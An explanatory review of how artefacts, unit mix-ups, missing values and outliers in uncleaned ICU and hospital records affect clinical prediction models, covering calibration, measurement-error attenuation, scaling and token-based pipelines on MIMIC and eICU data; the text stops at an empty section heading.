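# Clinical machine-learning models trained on uncleaned hospital data: artefacts, sampling frequency and live use

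## What does routine hospital data look like before anyone cleans it?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an event such as death in hospital, kidney failure or a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Machine-learning models use the records of past patients to learn how measurements relate to outcomes. Most of those records come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of a patient's measurements, tests, treatments and notes. In intensive care units (ICUs), they also come from bedside monitors, which automatically capture vital signs and waveforms at rates from hundreds of times a second to once a minute.

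Hospitals collect routine data to treat patients and to document and bill for the treatment. The data contain sensor faults, typing errors, mixed-up units and long gaps, and researchers often spend months correcting them before they train a model. Nobody has time for that on the ward, where a model has to produce its estimate while the patient is still in the bed. Researchers are therefore interested in uncleaned data, meaning routine data that no person has checked or corrected by hand, although software may have processed them automatically. It is not yet clear whether models trained on such data work on live patients. Most of the evidence comes from intensive care, which generates the most data per patient and has several large databases open to researchers.

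### One blood pressure value, from the artery to the database

To follow a patient's blood pressure continuously, a doctor can place a thin catheter in the artery at the wrist. Fluid in the attached tubing transmits the pressure to a transducer, which turns it into an electrical signal, and a cable carries the signal to the bedside monitor.

Bertrand, Goury and colleagues (2025), in *Applied physiology at the bedside*, describe two opposite ways that the tubing of a blood-pressure line can distort readings. In underdamping, the pressure wave keeps oscillating after each beat, so the monitor shows too high a systolic pressure (the peak of the beat) and too low a diastolic pressure (the trough). In overdamping, an air bubble, a clot or a kink flattens the wave, and the errors are reversed. Staff must also zero the transducer against air pressure. To test the line, they briefly open it to a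 fluid source at 300 mmHg and watch how the trace settles. During that flush, the monitor displays a pressure unrelated to the patient's. Such a value is an artefact, meaning that it was produced by the sensor, the device or its handling rather than by the patient's physiology.

Hug, Clifford and Reisner, in *Clinician blood pressure documentation of stable intensive care patients*, describe how readings reached the chart at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The monitors there sampled the pressure wave 125 times a second. The charting software copied the current reading into a form, and the nurse accepted or edited it, typically once an hour, so one reading was charted for every 450,000 samples. Part of the monitor's own processing is hidden, because manufacturers often keep their signal filters secret, as Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016) note in *Machine Learning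 and Decision Support in Critical Care*.

A nurse's confirmation removes some artefacts from monitor readings. Hug and his co-authors compared nurse-confirmed values with an automatic archive, which discarded stretches of waveform that looked unreliable and took the median of what remained from the last six minutes. They used 35,659 episodes from 757 ICU visits, each beginning with at least four stable hours, and counted how often a mean pressure of 70 mmHg or less came before a confirmed fall in pressure within the next four hours. At an equal rate of false warnings, the automatic values were already low before 28 percent of the falls and the nurses' values before 21 percent. This advantage depended on the filter. Without one, fewer than 5 percent of the low readings in the automatic archive preceded a real fall. With the strictest filter the share approached 80 percent, compared with less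 than 50 percent for the nurses' readings. The study covered one hospital and patients who were stable at the start, so the gap between nurse and software may not hold elsewhere, but the 5 percent figure is still a strong reason for caution about raw monitor data.

The value then enters the EHR with a time attached, and often with more than one. Finally a research team copies it into a database, removes names and shifts the dates so that nobody can identify the patient. Three public databases recur throughout the literature:

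- MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from the Boston hospital just described. Its third version, MIMIC-III, holds over 60,000 ICU admissions, and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019.
- The eICU database, which Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) present in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, holds 200,859 ICU stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015.
- HiRID, from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, holds almost 34,000 admissions, with monitor values as often as every two minutes.

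The eICU database keeps two versions of the same vital signs, one charted by nurses and one taken directly from the monitors. The monitors sent a value every minute, and the database stores the median of each five minutes, which nobody has verified. The median removes brief artefacts but not longer ones. If the five mean pressures are 72, 71, 290, 70 and 73, the database stores 72. If the arterial line stays open to the flush bag for three of the five minutes, the database stores the artefact. The median also removes a real drop in pressure that lasts two minutes.

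### The kinds of fault

Artefacts come from ordinary care, as patients move and nurses flush lines, draw blood through them and disconnect sensors. *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models* simulates a flush as a square wave of 5 to 20 seconds, and a clot in the line as a gradual narrowing between systolic and diastolic pressure. A flush is easy to spot, but a clot is much harder because its readings could be real values from another patient. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the similar example of a slipped bladder catheter with a temperature probe. It may record 32 °C for a while, which is normal for a patient whom doctors are deliberately cooling but implausible for most others.

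Hospital staff make mistakes when they enter data. In a project at the Kepler University Hospital in Linz, Austria, some records had the patient number and the hospital stay number swapped (Maletzky, 2022, *Lifting Hospital Electronic Health Record Data Treasures*). Staff also favour some values over neighbouring ones when they chart vital signs, which is harder to see. This habit varies by hospital, specialty and patient age, according to *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*.

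Unit mix-ups are the easiest fault to demonstrate with arithmetic. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean temperature of 38.6 °C with a standard deviation of 9.9 in a public sample of 2,353 eICU stays. No group of living patients would have that spread. A normal 98.6 °F recorded as Celsius is about 62 degrees too high, and one such value in forty would be enough to produce roughly that mean and standard deviation.

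The same sample contained negative Glasgow Coma Scale scores, which were codes for "missing". The scale grades consciousness by eye, movement and speech responses, each with a minimum score of 1, so if nobody removes the codes, an unassessed patient appears more deeply unconscious than the scale allows. Zero is a worse code because it can also be a real measurement. Johnson and colleagues mention monitors that store a missing heart rate as 0, and Albu and colleagues cite a database in which a heart rate of 0 marked admissions that didn't correspond to a real patient. In an ICU, a zero between two normal readings can also mean that the heart stopped and staff restarted it.

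Some values are measured correctly but still mislead. Red blood cells that burst in a blood sample release potassium, so the laboratory reports a higher level than the patient has. The warning is often in a free-text comment, which a doctor reads but a program for numerical data skips. Laboratories also report results such as ">120.0" when a value exceeds the range of the test, and a program that accepts only numbers discards these results, which are the most extreme in the file.

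Timestamp errors are harder to notice. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse examines a patient at 09:12 and types in the finding at 11:31, after the round, but the software files it under the scheduled time of 08:00. Anyone who trains a model on the stored record will assume that the finding was available at 08:00. The gap can be longer for blood cultures, because the record may carry the time of the blood draw although the positive result arrived more than a day later. Devices with unsynchronised clocks also cause errors.

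Routine hospital data also has gaps because a cable comes loose, a ward has fewer nurses at the weekend, or nobody saw a reason to order a test.

### How often the faults occur

Estimates of the error rate depend on how errors are identified. The simplest method is a plausibility range, which counts any value below a lower limit or above an upper limit as an error. *Errors in Vital Sign Recording Within a Publicly Accessible ICU Research Database* (O'Halloran, Veldhoen and Maslove, 2019) applied such ranges to both versions of the eICU vital signs, the unverified monitor data and the values that nurses had verified. In the monitor data, 15.1 percent of central venous pressures (the pressure in the large veins near the heart), 3.1 percent of temperatures and 0.85 percent of blood pressures were probable errors. Many of the central venous pressure errors clustered around 270 mmHg, perhaps because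 an infusion was pressing on the line at the time, and most of the temperature errors were Fahrenheit values. Over 99 percent of heart rates and oxygen saturations were realistic. Among the nurse-verified values, the error rates were lower, at 4.31 percent for central venous pressure and 0.40 percent for temperature.

These figures are minimum estimates, because a range check catches impossible values but misses wrong ones that look normal, such as the pressure from a half-clotted line. People who watch the patient find more. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine*, observers noted artefacts as they happened during anaesthesia, and these affected 349 of 5,711 blood pressure values (6.1 percent). That is about seven times the eICU rate for blood pressure, though the settings differ and many of the artefacts were short, with only 2.1 percent of values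 involving one that lasted 30 seconds or more. Counts from the continuous waveform are higher still. *Effect of artifacts upon the pressure reactivity index* reports an average of 166 artefacts per patient per day in signals of arterial pressure and pressure inside the skull, or about one every nine minutes.

*Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared chart entries with bedside devices for 27 children on ventilators in June 2025, using 110 bedside observations. The researchers matched each charted vital sign to the monitor value nearest in time, at most a minute away. Systolic pressure from an arterial line differed by a median of 4 mmHg, about 4.5 percent, but once by 31 mmHg. Heart rate differed by a median of 11.4 beats per minute and once by 87. Ventilator settings agreed almost perfectly,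 but drug infusion records matched the pump only about 31 percent of the time on average. In the log of administered drugs, most mismatches were drugs that were running but unrecorded, or recorded but not running. The study is small, and the true match rate for infusions is probably higher, because the researchers accepted chart entries up to 24 hours from the observation and doses change within a day. *Acute vital signs changes are underrepresented by a conventional electronic health record* (Lowry, Futterman and Gazit, 2022) found that the chart in a children's cardiac ICU leaves out many of the sudden changes that automatic recording captures.

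Missing values are far more common than wrong ones. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records* (De Andrade, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that some variables were missing in more than 80 percent of cases. Even monitor data have gaps. In one analysis of MIMIC-III cited in the review, only 12.5 percent of cases had heart rate for at least 99 percent of the time. This is partly because not every patient gets every sensor. In the eICU monitor data, 96 percent of stays have a heart rate, 23 percent an arterial-line pressure and 10 percent a temperature.

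### What a gap can reveal

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing, and *Beyond Volume* (Feldman, Faust and colleagues, 2017) applies this scheme to medical records. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a cable fails. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the record contains, for example if doctors order a test less often for young patients and the record gives the age. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody wrote down. When a doctor orders a lactate test because the patient "looks bad", the data are missing not at random, because the patients without a result are mostly those whose result would have been normal.

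In hospital data, whether and when staff measured something is often a clue to the patient's condition, which researchers call informative missingness. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). Hospitals draw routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds, and a sample taken at another hour suggests that someone was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of a test order can predict death better than the test result does.

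A patient with missing values may still be unwell. In *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) examined 16,795 sets of vital signs from 200 surgical patients in a British hospital. They found a value that should have triggered an alert in 15.1 percent of the incomplete sets and 7.6 percent of the complete ones. A nurse may leave a set of vital signs unfinished because the patient is deteriorating, whereas a missing laboratory test may mean that nobody was worried.

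A model can make predictions from these patterns alone. In a study that de Andrade and colleagues summarise, researchers predicted death in the ICU solely from which laboratory tests were missing and reached an AUROC of about 0.68. Adding the same indicators to the test results raised the AUROC by at most 0.043.

### How researchers score a prediction model

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 0.68 above means the patient who died had the higher predicted risk in about two of three such pairs. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it would stay the same if a fault in the data halved all of them.

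Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent go on to have the outcome. Doctors who act when the predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold need good calibration as much as a good ranking of patients by risk.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

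Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A perfect Brier score is zero. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 contributes 0.64 to the average if he dies and 0.04 if he survives. The score needs a baseline because even a useless model can score close to zero when the outcome is rare. About 9 percent of eICU patients die in hospital, so a model that gives everyone a risk of 9 percent scores 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.08, even though its AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

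### Why cleaning by hand is slow

The Linz project shows how much work cleaning takes. It covered more than 150,000 patients over ten years and about a billion data items, not counting waveforms, from three hospital systems. One system stored monitor data by bed, without patient numbers, so the team had to work out from the bed records who was in each bed at each moment. The meanings of drug codes changed over the years. The waveforms contained half-second stretches of constant low values, and the team first suspected a slipped sensor. But when they cut one out, the two ends of the curve fitted together smoothly, so the monitor had apparently inserted the stretch. The team left these stretches in because they did not appear in all signals at once and removing them would have put the signals out of sync.

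A quick first look revealed none of these problems, and generic cleaning software solved only a few of them. Maletzky estimates that a hospital that wants to use an existing model must repeat about 75 percent of the original preparation work. He also warns that data exported directly from a hospital have many problems that MIMIC and eICU do not, so error rates in hospital exports may be higher than those found in the public databases.

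Albu and colleagues reached a similar view while working on bloodstream infections at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. They list more than 40 problems, including invented patients that technicians use to test software, duplicate admissions, and diagnoses that clerks code only after discharge. Many of the problems, like these, have nothing to do with odd-looking numbers, and dealing with each one takes someone who knows both the database and the ward.

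In the anaesthesia study, reviewers who searched the stored blood pressure records for artefacts found 14 percent of those that live observers had noted. According to the observers, 60 percent of the values the reviewers marked were not artefacts. The reviewers spent a median of 25 seconds on each record, so slower ones might do better, but much of the evidence, such as a patient turning over or a hand on the tubing, is gone by the time anyone reviews the record.

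Albu and colleagues also object to manual correction, even when it is right, because nobody can repeat it at the moment of prediction. A model trained on hand-corrected values then receives uncorrected ones on the ward, which alone may lower its accuracy. They advise researchers to make only corrections that a program can reproduce on live data, using values already recorded at the time of prediction, and sometimes to leave an error as it is.

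## How does a wrong measurement change a prediction?

When live data contain errors that the training data did not, the harm depends on the kind of error. Random error scatters readings around the true value, so a cuff might give three readings in a row of 118, 124 and 121 mmHg for a patient whose pressure is steady. Systematic error shifts all readings in the same way, for example because nobody zeroed the transducer. Outcome-related (differential) error differs between patients who later have the event and those who do not.

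The effect of a wrong measurement is easiest to calculate for logistic regression, a common method for clinical risk scores. It multiplies each measurement by a learned weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of the event, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the risk. A risk of 50 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a risk of 9 percent to about −2.3.

### Random error flattens the slope

Suppose the true blood pressures in a group of patients have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. This is realistic. *Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) gives a standard deviation of 21 mmHg for the systolic pressures of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. Suppose also that the log-odds of death rise by 0.04 for each mmHg of lower pressure, and that the readings contain a random error with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg.

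The error spreads the readings out but adds no information about who will die. In linear regression, the slope is the covariance of reading and outcome divided by the variance of the readings. Random error leaves the covariance as it was and adds its own variance to the denominator, so the slope shrinks:

learned slope = true slope × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

Statisticians call this fraction the attenuation factor or reliability ratio. Here it is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, so the model learns a slope of about −0.032 instead of −0.04.

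The flatter slope is right for noisy readings because, when a reading is far from the mean, part of the distance is probably error. Patients whose readings are 40 mmHg below the mean have true pressures that are on average only 32 mmHg below it. At 0.04 per mmHg, a difference of 32 mmHg adds 1.28 to the log-odds, the same amount the flatter slope gives for the full 40 mmHg.

According to *Reflection on modern methods*, the formula assumes that the error averages zero, has the same spread for everyone, is independent of the true value and of the errors in other readings, and is unrelated to the outcome. The step from 40 to 32 mmHg also requires normal distributions. For logistic regression the factor is only approximate. The approximation works if the predictor has a small to moderate effect or the error is small (Nab and Groenwold, 2021, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error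 using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*).

In a hospital, the spread of measurement error often differs between patients. If some patients have their blood pressure measured by an arterial line and others by a less precise cuff, a single slope learned from both groups will be too flat for the first group and too steep for the second.

When a model has several predictors, it is hard to foresee even whether measurement error will weaken or strengthen a predictor's apparent effect. Brakenhoff and colleagues added random error to real measurements and refitted a model of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Error in systolic pressure weakened its apparent effect, as the formula predicts. But when they added error only to the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, the apparent effect of systolic pressure grew. Patients with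 a low index had more events and slightly higher systolic pressures, so as the index became less reliable, part of its effect shifted to systolic pressure in the model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a general pattern, in which better-measured features take over part of the effect of noisy ones. This helps prediction as long as the errors stay the same. If the better measurement later deteriorates, the model gives it too much weight.

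### Noise in training, in use, or in both

Random error can affect the readings a model is trained on, the readings it is used on, or both. The table continues the example of a reading 40 mmHg below the mean. It assumes that a patient with an average reading has a 9 percent risk of death, roughly the hospital death rate in the eICU database.

| Training data | Data in use | Model adds to log-odds | Correct amount | Predicted risk | Correct risk |
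|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1.60 | 1.60 | 33% | 33% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 1.28 | 1.28 | 26% | 26% |
| Clean | Noisy | 1.60 | 1.28 | 33% | 26% |
| Noisy | Clean | 1.28 | 1.60 | 26% | 33% |

If the error is the same in training and in use, the predicted risks are right on average, although the learned slope understates the true effect of blood pressure. Predictions are too extreme in both directions when a model trained on clean data is used on noisy readings, and too close to the average when a model trained on noisy data is used on clean ones.

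Researchers measure this with the calibration slope, which they get by regressing the observed outcomes on the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. In the example, the slope is 0.8 for the model trained on clean readings and applied to noisy ones, and 1.25 for the model trained on noisy readings and applied to clean ones.

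With a single predictor, a flatter slope doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC depends only on the data in use. A slope of −0.04 and a spread of 20 mmHg imply that patients who die have pressures about 16 mmHg lower on average than those who survive. If the pressures in both groups are normally distributed with that spread, the AUROC is 0.71 on clean readings and 0.69 on noisy ones, whichever data the model was trained on. Training on data with the same errors as the data in use therefore protects calibration, but it can't recover the information lost to noise.

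Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated much larger mismatches. They fitted logistic models to 2,000 simulated patients, tested them on another 2,000, and repeated this 10,000 times for each scenario. The standard deviation of the error was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the true spread. These are their results for a single predictor with purely random error:

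| Readings in use, compared with training | AUROC in training | AUROC in use | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Equally precise | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

The last row is the most misleading, because a hospital that checked only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved when its predictions had become badly wrong. Half of the simulated patients had the event, so with a slope of 3.11 a predicted risk of 62 percent corresponds to a true risk of about 82 percent. Luijken and her co-authors conclude that researchers should train on measurements like those in the intended clinical setting, and that collecting unusually precise data for development may be counterproductive.

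The same reasoning applies to statistical corrections for random error. Nab and Groenwold used data on pregnant women whose blood pressure midwives measured every half hour. Repeated readings of the same woman varied with a standard deviation of about 7 mmHg, giving a reliability of 0.6. A 10 mmHg increase in blood pressure was associated with 1.18 µmol/L more creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, before correction and 2.04 µmol/L more after it. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how blood pressure and kidney function are related. But a model that must predict from one ordinary reading needs the uncorrected slope, because the corrected slope doesn't match readings that still contain random error.

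Models with many inputs can lose far more AUROC than the single-predictor formula suggests. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) reports tests of death prediction on MIMIC-IV data with added random noise. With noise at 10 percent of the signal's standard deviation, the best model's AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.893, and at 30 percent it fell to 0.825. A single predictor with an AUROC of 0.923 would still reach about 0.914 at 30 percent noise. This may be because a large model relies on small differences between related inputs, which noise easily hides. A model trained only on clean data would also overreact to the noise.

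### Errors that move in one direction

If a badly zeroed transducer reads 10 mmHg too low for every patient, the model trained on clean data adds 0.4 to everyone's log-odds. A patient with a true risk of 9 percent then gets a prediction of 13 percent. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not reveal the fault. Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, derived this result for logistic regression, provided the shift is equal in patients with and without the disease. They illustrated it with D-dimer, a blood marker that doctors use when they suspect a clot in a deep vein.

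A constant shift in a measurement does no harm if it is already in the training data, because the model's constant term absorbs it. Recording everyone's temperature in Fahrenheit is also harmless, because the model learns a smaller weight and a different constant. If the fault affects only one ward or a few patients, no single constant can correct for it, and the order in which the model ranks patients also changes.

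Some systematic errors grow with the true value. For example, Luijken and colleagues mention that heavier people may understate their weight by more. Such an error shrinks the measured differences between patients but not the random error. In their simulations, halving how much the measured value changed with the true value lowered the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.635, although the random error was the same in training and in use.

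Outcome-related errors can make a model look better than it should. In the blood pressure example, suppose recorded pressures are 5 mmHg too low in patients who later die and accurate in everyone else. The gap between the groups grows from 16 to 21 mmHg, and the AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.77. If the recording practice changes, the gain disappears. Luijken and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which measurements were more precise for patients who would have the event, but only in the training data. The AUROC fell from 0.730 to 0.707 in use, and the calibration slope was 0.78. When the training measurements were less precise for those patients, the AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.707 in use, but the slope was 1.86.

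Such errors can also appear after a hospital introduces a model. Doctors who know which measurements the model uses may take them more carefully in patients they are worried about, and this care was missing when the researchers collected the training data.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) point out in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that the choice and timing of tests, as well as their results, can predict outcomes, and that both differ between hospitals. A powerful model can even base its predictions partly on which machine took a chest X-ray. Lasko and his co-authors don't regard this as cheating, because radiologists also want to know who ordered an image and why. They suspect that such differences between hospitals explain many failures at new sites, but they knew of no experiment comparing the effect of these differences with that of researchers'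 own mistakes.

### Mismatches in real clinical data

The simulations used invented patients and deliberately large errors. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) tested nine realistic measurement mismatches on real data in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*. They used models for ovarian cancer, an inherited cancer syndrome and early pregnancy. In each test they fitted the model with one predictor measured one way, then applied it to the same patients with that predictor measured another way, so only the measurement could explain a change.

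Calibration slopes ranged from 0.50 to 1.67, while the AUROC changed by at most 0.08. Both extreme slopes came from the same test, in which the researchers swapped blood and urine measurements of a pregnancy hormone. This test had only 75 patients, so its figures are uncertain, and the slope of 0.50 has a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.91. Swapping two laboratory kits that measure the hormone in blood made almost no difference, because their results agreed closely.

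One of the ovarian cancer tests shows that omitting a processing step can do the same harm as using a worse instrument. The original model capped the diameter of the tumour's solid part at 50 mm. When the researchers applied the model without the cap, the calibration slope fell to 0.71 and the model overestimated the risks, but the AUROC dropped by less than 0.01. The dataset included 5,914 women, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A model trained and used without the cap had almost the same AUROC as one trained and used with it.

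### One impossible heart rate

The attenuation formula covers moderate, well-behaved errors but is little help with extreme ones, such as a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats per minute. That was the highest heart rate in the MIMIC-III data that *Beyond the Model* (Subedar, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used to compare eleven ways of filtering ICU records. A plausibility range of 1 to 600 removed 507 of the 1,158,296 heart rate values, about one in 2,300. The median stayed at 86, but the standard deviation fell from 9,291.5 to 24.4.

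Almost all of that difference comes from the single highest value. It adds about 86 million to the variance, which alone would give a standard deviation of about 9,291. It also accounts for nearly all of the rise in the mean from 90 to 98.6.

Before training, researchers usually standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The two columns show how this changes a dangerously slow and a dangerously fast heart rate.

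| | All values | Without the 507 values |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.6 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 9,291.5 | 24.4 |
| 40 beats per minute becomes | −0.006 | −2.05 |
| 180 beats per minute becomes | +0.009 | +3.69 |

With the outlier included, the model receives almost identical values for the two patients. The difference is still there in the later decimal places, but the model needs a weight about 380 times as large to use it. Neural networks and many linear models start with small weights and adjust them step by step, in proportion to the size of the input. Gradient descent, the simplest such method, would need roughly 145,000 (380 × 380) times as many steps to reach the same result. Newer methods adapt their step size, which helps, but researchers often also add a penalty on large weights, which makes the required weight harder to reach.

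The outlier also distorts the fit directly. If the log-odds of death rose by 0.01 for each extra beat per minute, this reading would add about 100,000 to them. If the patient survived, this reading alone would add about 100,000 to the error that the model is trained to reduce, as much as about 330,000 ordinary readings from patients with a 9 percent risk of death. The easiest way to reduce that error is to bring the weight for heart rate close to zero.

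Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a wrong measurement. When Subedar and colleagues averaged heart rates over the first 24 hours of each stay, the standard deviation was still 2,590.9, and the highest average was 555,652. One reading of 9,999,999 and 17 readings of about 102 would give that average.

Leaving out standardisation isn't a good option either, because unscaled data can slow down the training of gradient-based models or prevent it from succeeding, according to *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn. Min-max scaling, which maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, fails in the same way as standardisation. For example, *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction*, a 2026 study, reports outliers hundreds of times larger than the mean in recordings of the brain's electrical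 activity, often because someone had disconnected or adjusted an electrode. These outliers squeezed most other values towards zero. The best scaling tried in the study used the 1st and 99th percentiles as its limits.

An outlier can also first appear in live use, after the model was trained on clean data. A linear model that adds 0.01 to its score for each beat per minute would then give the patient with 9,999,999 beats per minute a risk of almost 100 percent.

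### Why decision trees tolerate outliers

A decision tree splits patients by yes-or-no questions such as "is the heart rate above 120?", and gradient-boosted trees add up the results of many small trees. A value matters only through which side of each split it falls on. Replacing 9,999,999 with 460 would leave the same patients on each side of nearly every possible split. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) state in *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* that any transformation that preserves the order of the values leaves a tree's predictions unchanged.

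Other models can gain the same protection if researchers replace each value with its rank or percentile bin. The highest percentile of the MIMIC-III heart rates contains about 11,600 values, so even if all 507 implausible ones were too high, they would make up less than 5 percent of that bin and barely move the boundaries of the other bins. However, real heart rates of 170 and 230 may end up in the same bin.

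*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets and found that boosted trees handled skewed and heavy-tailed variables much better than neural networks. The datasets covered many fields, so the size of this advantage may differ for hospital records. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that neural networks may need outlier removal or a scaling method that resists outliers. Preparing the inputs this way may therefore remove much of the trees' advantage on data with gross errors.

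Trees limit the damage from an outlier, but they treat it as a measurement. If a monitor stores a missing mean pressure as 0, a tree trained on clean data groups the patient with those who have the lowest real pressures. A linear model with the slope from the example would add 3.2 to the log-odds if the average pressure was 80 mmHg, which raises a risk of 9 percent to 71 percent. A tree trained on data with such zeros can do better, because it can split between 0 and the lowest real pressure and estimate the risk of patients with a missing value separately.

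Random error affects trees too. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026) cites evidence that it distorts the predictions of random forests, which average many trees, and their rankings of which variables matter. Suppose a tree splits at 65 mmHg and the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. A patient with a true pressure of 70 then has a 31 percent chance of being placed on the wrong side of the split, and a patient at 75 has a 16 percent chance. If the true risk jumps at 65 mmHg, the recorded data show a gradual rise, and a tree trained on them learns that rise.

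## How can a model learn from records nobody has cleaned?

Several models that take in hospital records without manual correction sort measurements into percentile bins, which keep one impossible heart rate from distorting all the others. These models treat a patient's record as a list of events in time order, much as a language model treats text as a list of words. Other models need a table with one row per time step and one column per measurement, so a program has to fill every empty cell before training starts. In both designs, software changes the data a good deal before they reach the model, although researchers have described both as working on raw or uncurated data.

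### Every entry becomes a token

In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) set out to predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III without cleaning the data, removing outliers or choosing variables. They kept every chart, laboratory and fluid-output entry that they could link to a patient, an ICU stay and a time.

A program then replaced each entry with a token, which is a label from a fixed vocabulary. If the value could be converted to a number, the program found which tenth of that variable's readings it fell into and made a token from the variable's name and the number of that tenth. Any other value kept its text, such as "full code", which means staff should try to resuscitate the patient if the heart stops. An empty field got a "missing" token, so the model could use informative missingness. A number with two decimal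 points stayed as text and became its own token, in case the same mistake recurred and was related to the outcome.

The same rule preserves results such as ">120.0", which programs for numerical data often discard. However, the model has to learn from examples that this token resembles the top bin. A typing error that never occurred in the training data has no learned meaning. A test that nobody ordered doesn't produce a "missing" token, because there is no entry to convert.

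The bins contain equal numbers of readings, so their widths differ. Half of the heart rates in the dataset lie between 73 and 98 beats per minute, where the bins are only about five beats wide. The top bin extends to the highest value recorded. With ten bins per numerical variable, the 4,862 types of event produced a vocabulary of 31,913 tokens.

A neural network cannot calculate with labels, so it assigns each token a vector, a list of 16 to 64 numbers that training adjusts. The next table shows one hour of an invented patient's data, with the vectors shortened to two numbers.

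| Entry in the record | Token | Vector | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate 84 | Heart rate, bin 5 | (0.1, 0.2) | 1 |
| Heart rate 9,999,999 | Heart rate, bin 10 | (0.9, −0.3) | 2 |
| Systolic pressure, empty field | Systolic pressure, missing | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 |
| Code status: full code | Code status, full code | (−0.2, 0.1) | 1 |

(In the illustration that Deasy and colleagues give, a heart rate of 84 falls into bin 8, but the median they report is 85, so it belongs just below the middle.)

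The model also learns the weights, which let it count some tokens more than others. The weighted average of the four vectors is (0.42, 0.06), and this vector represents the whole hour. A recurrent network combines it with a running summary of the earlier hours and gives a new estimate of the risk of death. It repeats this every hour for the first 48 hours.

Without the false heart rate, the average would be (0.10, 0.30). The error shifts the average this much because the invented hour has only four entries. Early in a real stay, the average patient had 45 to 50 entries an hour, so a false one with double weight would make up about 4 percent of the average. Averaging protects less against errors when entries are sparse. Deasy and colleagues describe an hour with only six entries, in which the model gave priority to the name of the medical service and a note that the patient had no known drug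 allergies.

### What the extra data added

The pipeline kept 208.6 million events, compared with 31.9 million in the benchmark version of MIMIC that earlier studies had used. The benchmark is smaller because its designers selected a limited set of variables, so most of the additional events are other kinds of entry rather than faulty readings that cleaning would have removed.

After 48 hours of data, the model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.85. Two standard severity scores, SAPS II and OASIS, reached 0.72 and 0.76 in an earlier analysis of similar patients. These scores use the first 24 hours of data, but the model reached 0.77 after 12 hours. The model worked best with 10 bins, compared with 5 or 20.

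The model differed from the scores in number of variables, use of trends and type of algorithm, as well as in tolerance of errors. Deasy and colleagues judged it about as accurate as published deep-learning models for hospital records. They did not train their own network on a cleaned copy of the same data, which would have shown how much the errors affected its accuracy. All the data were stored records from one hospital.

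Keeping every entry also means including some that reflect what staff already know. Resuscitation instructions, a note naming a relative who can give consent, and a visit from a priest all strongly predicted death. A live model could legitimately use these entries if they were already in the record when it made its prediction. But a warning based on a priest's visit comes too late to help doctors much.

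### When the outlier is a very sick patient

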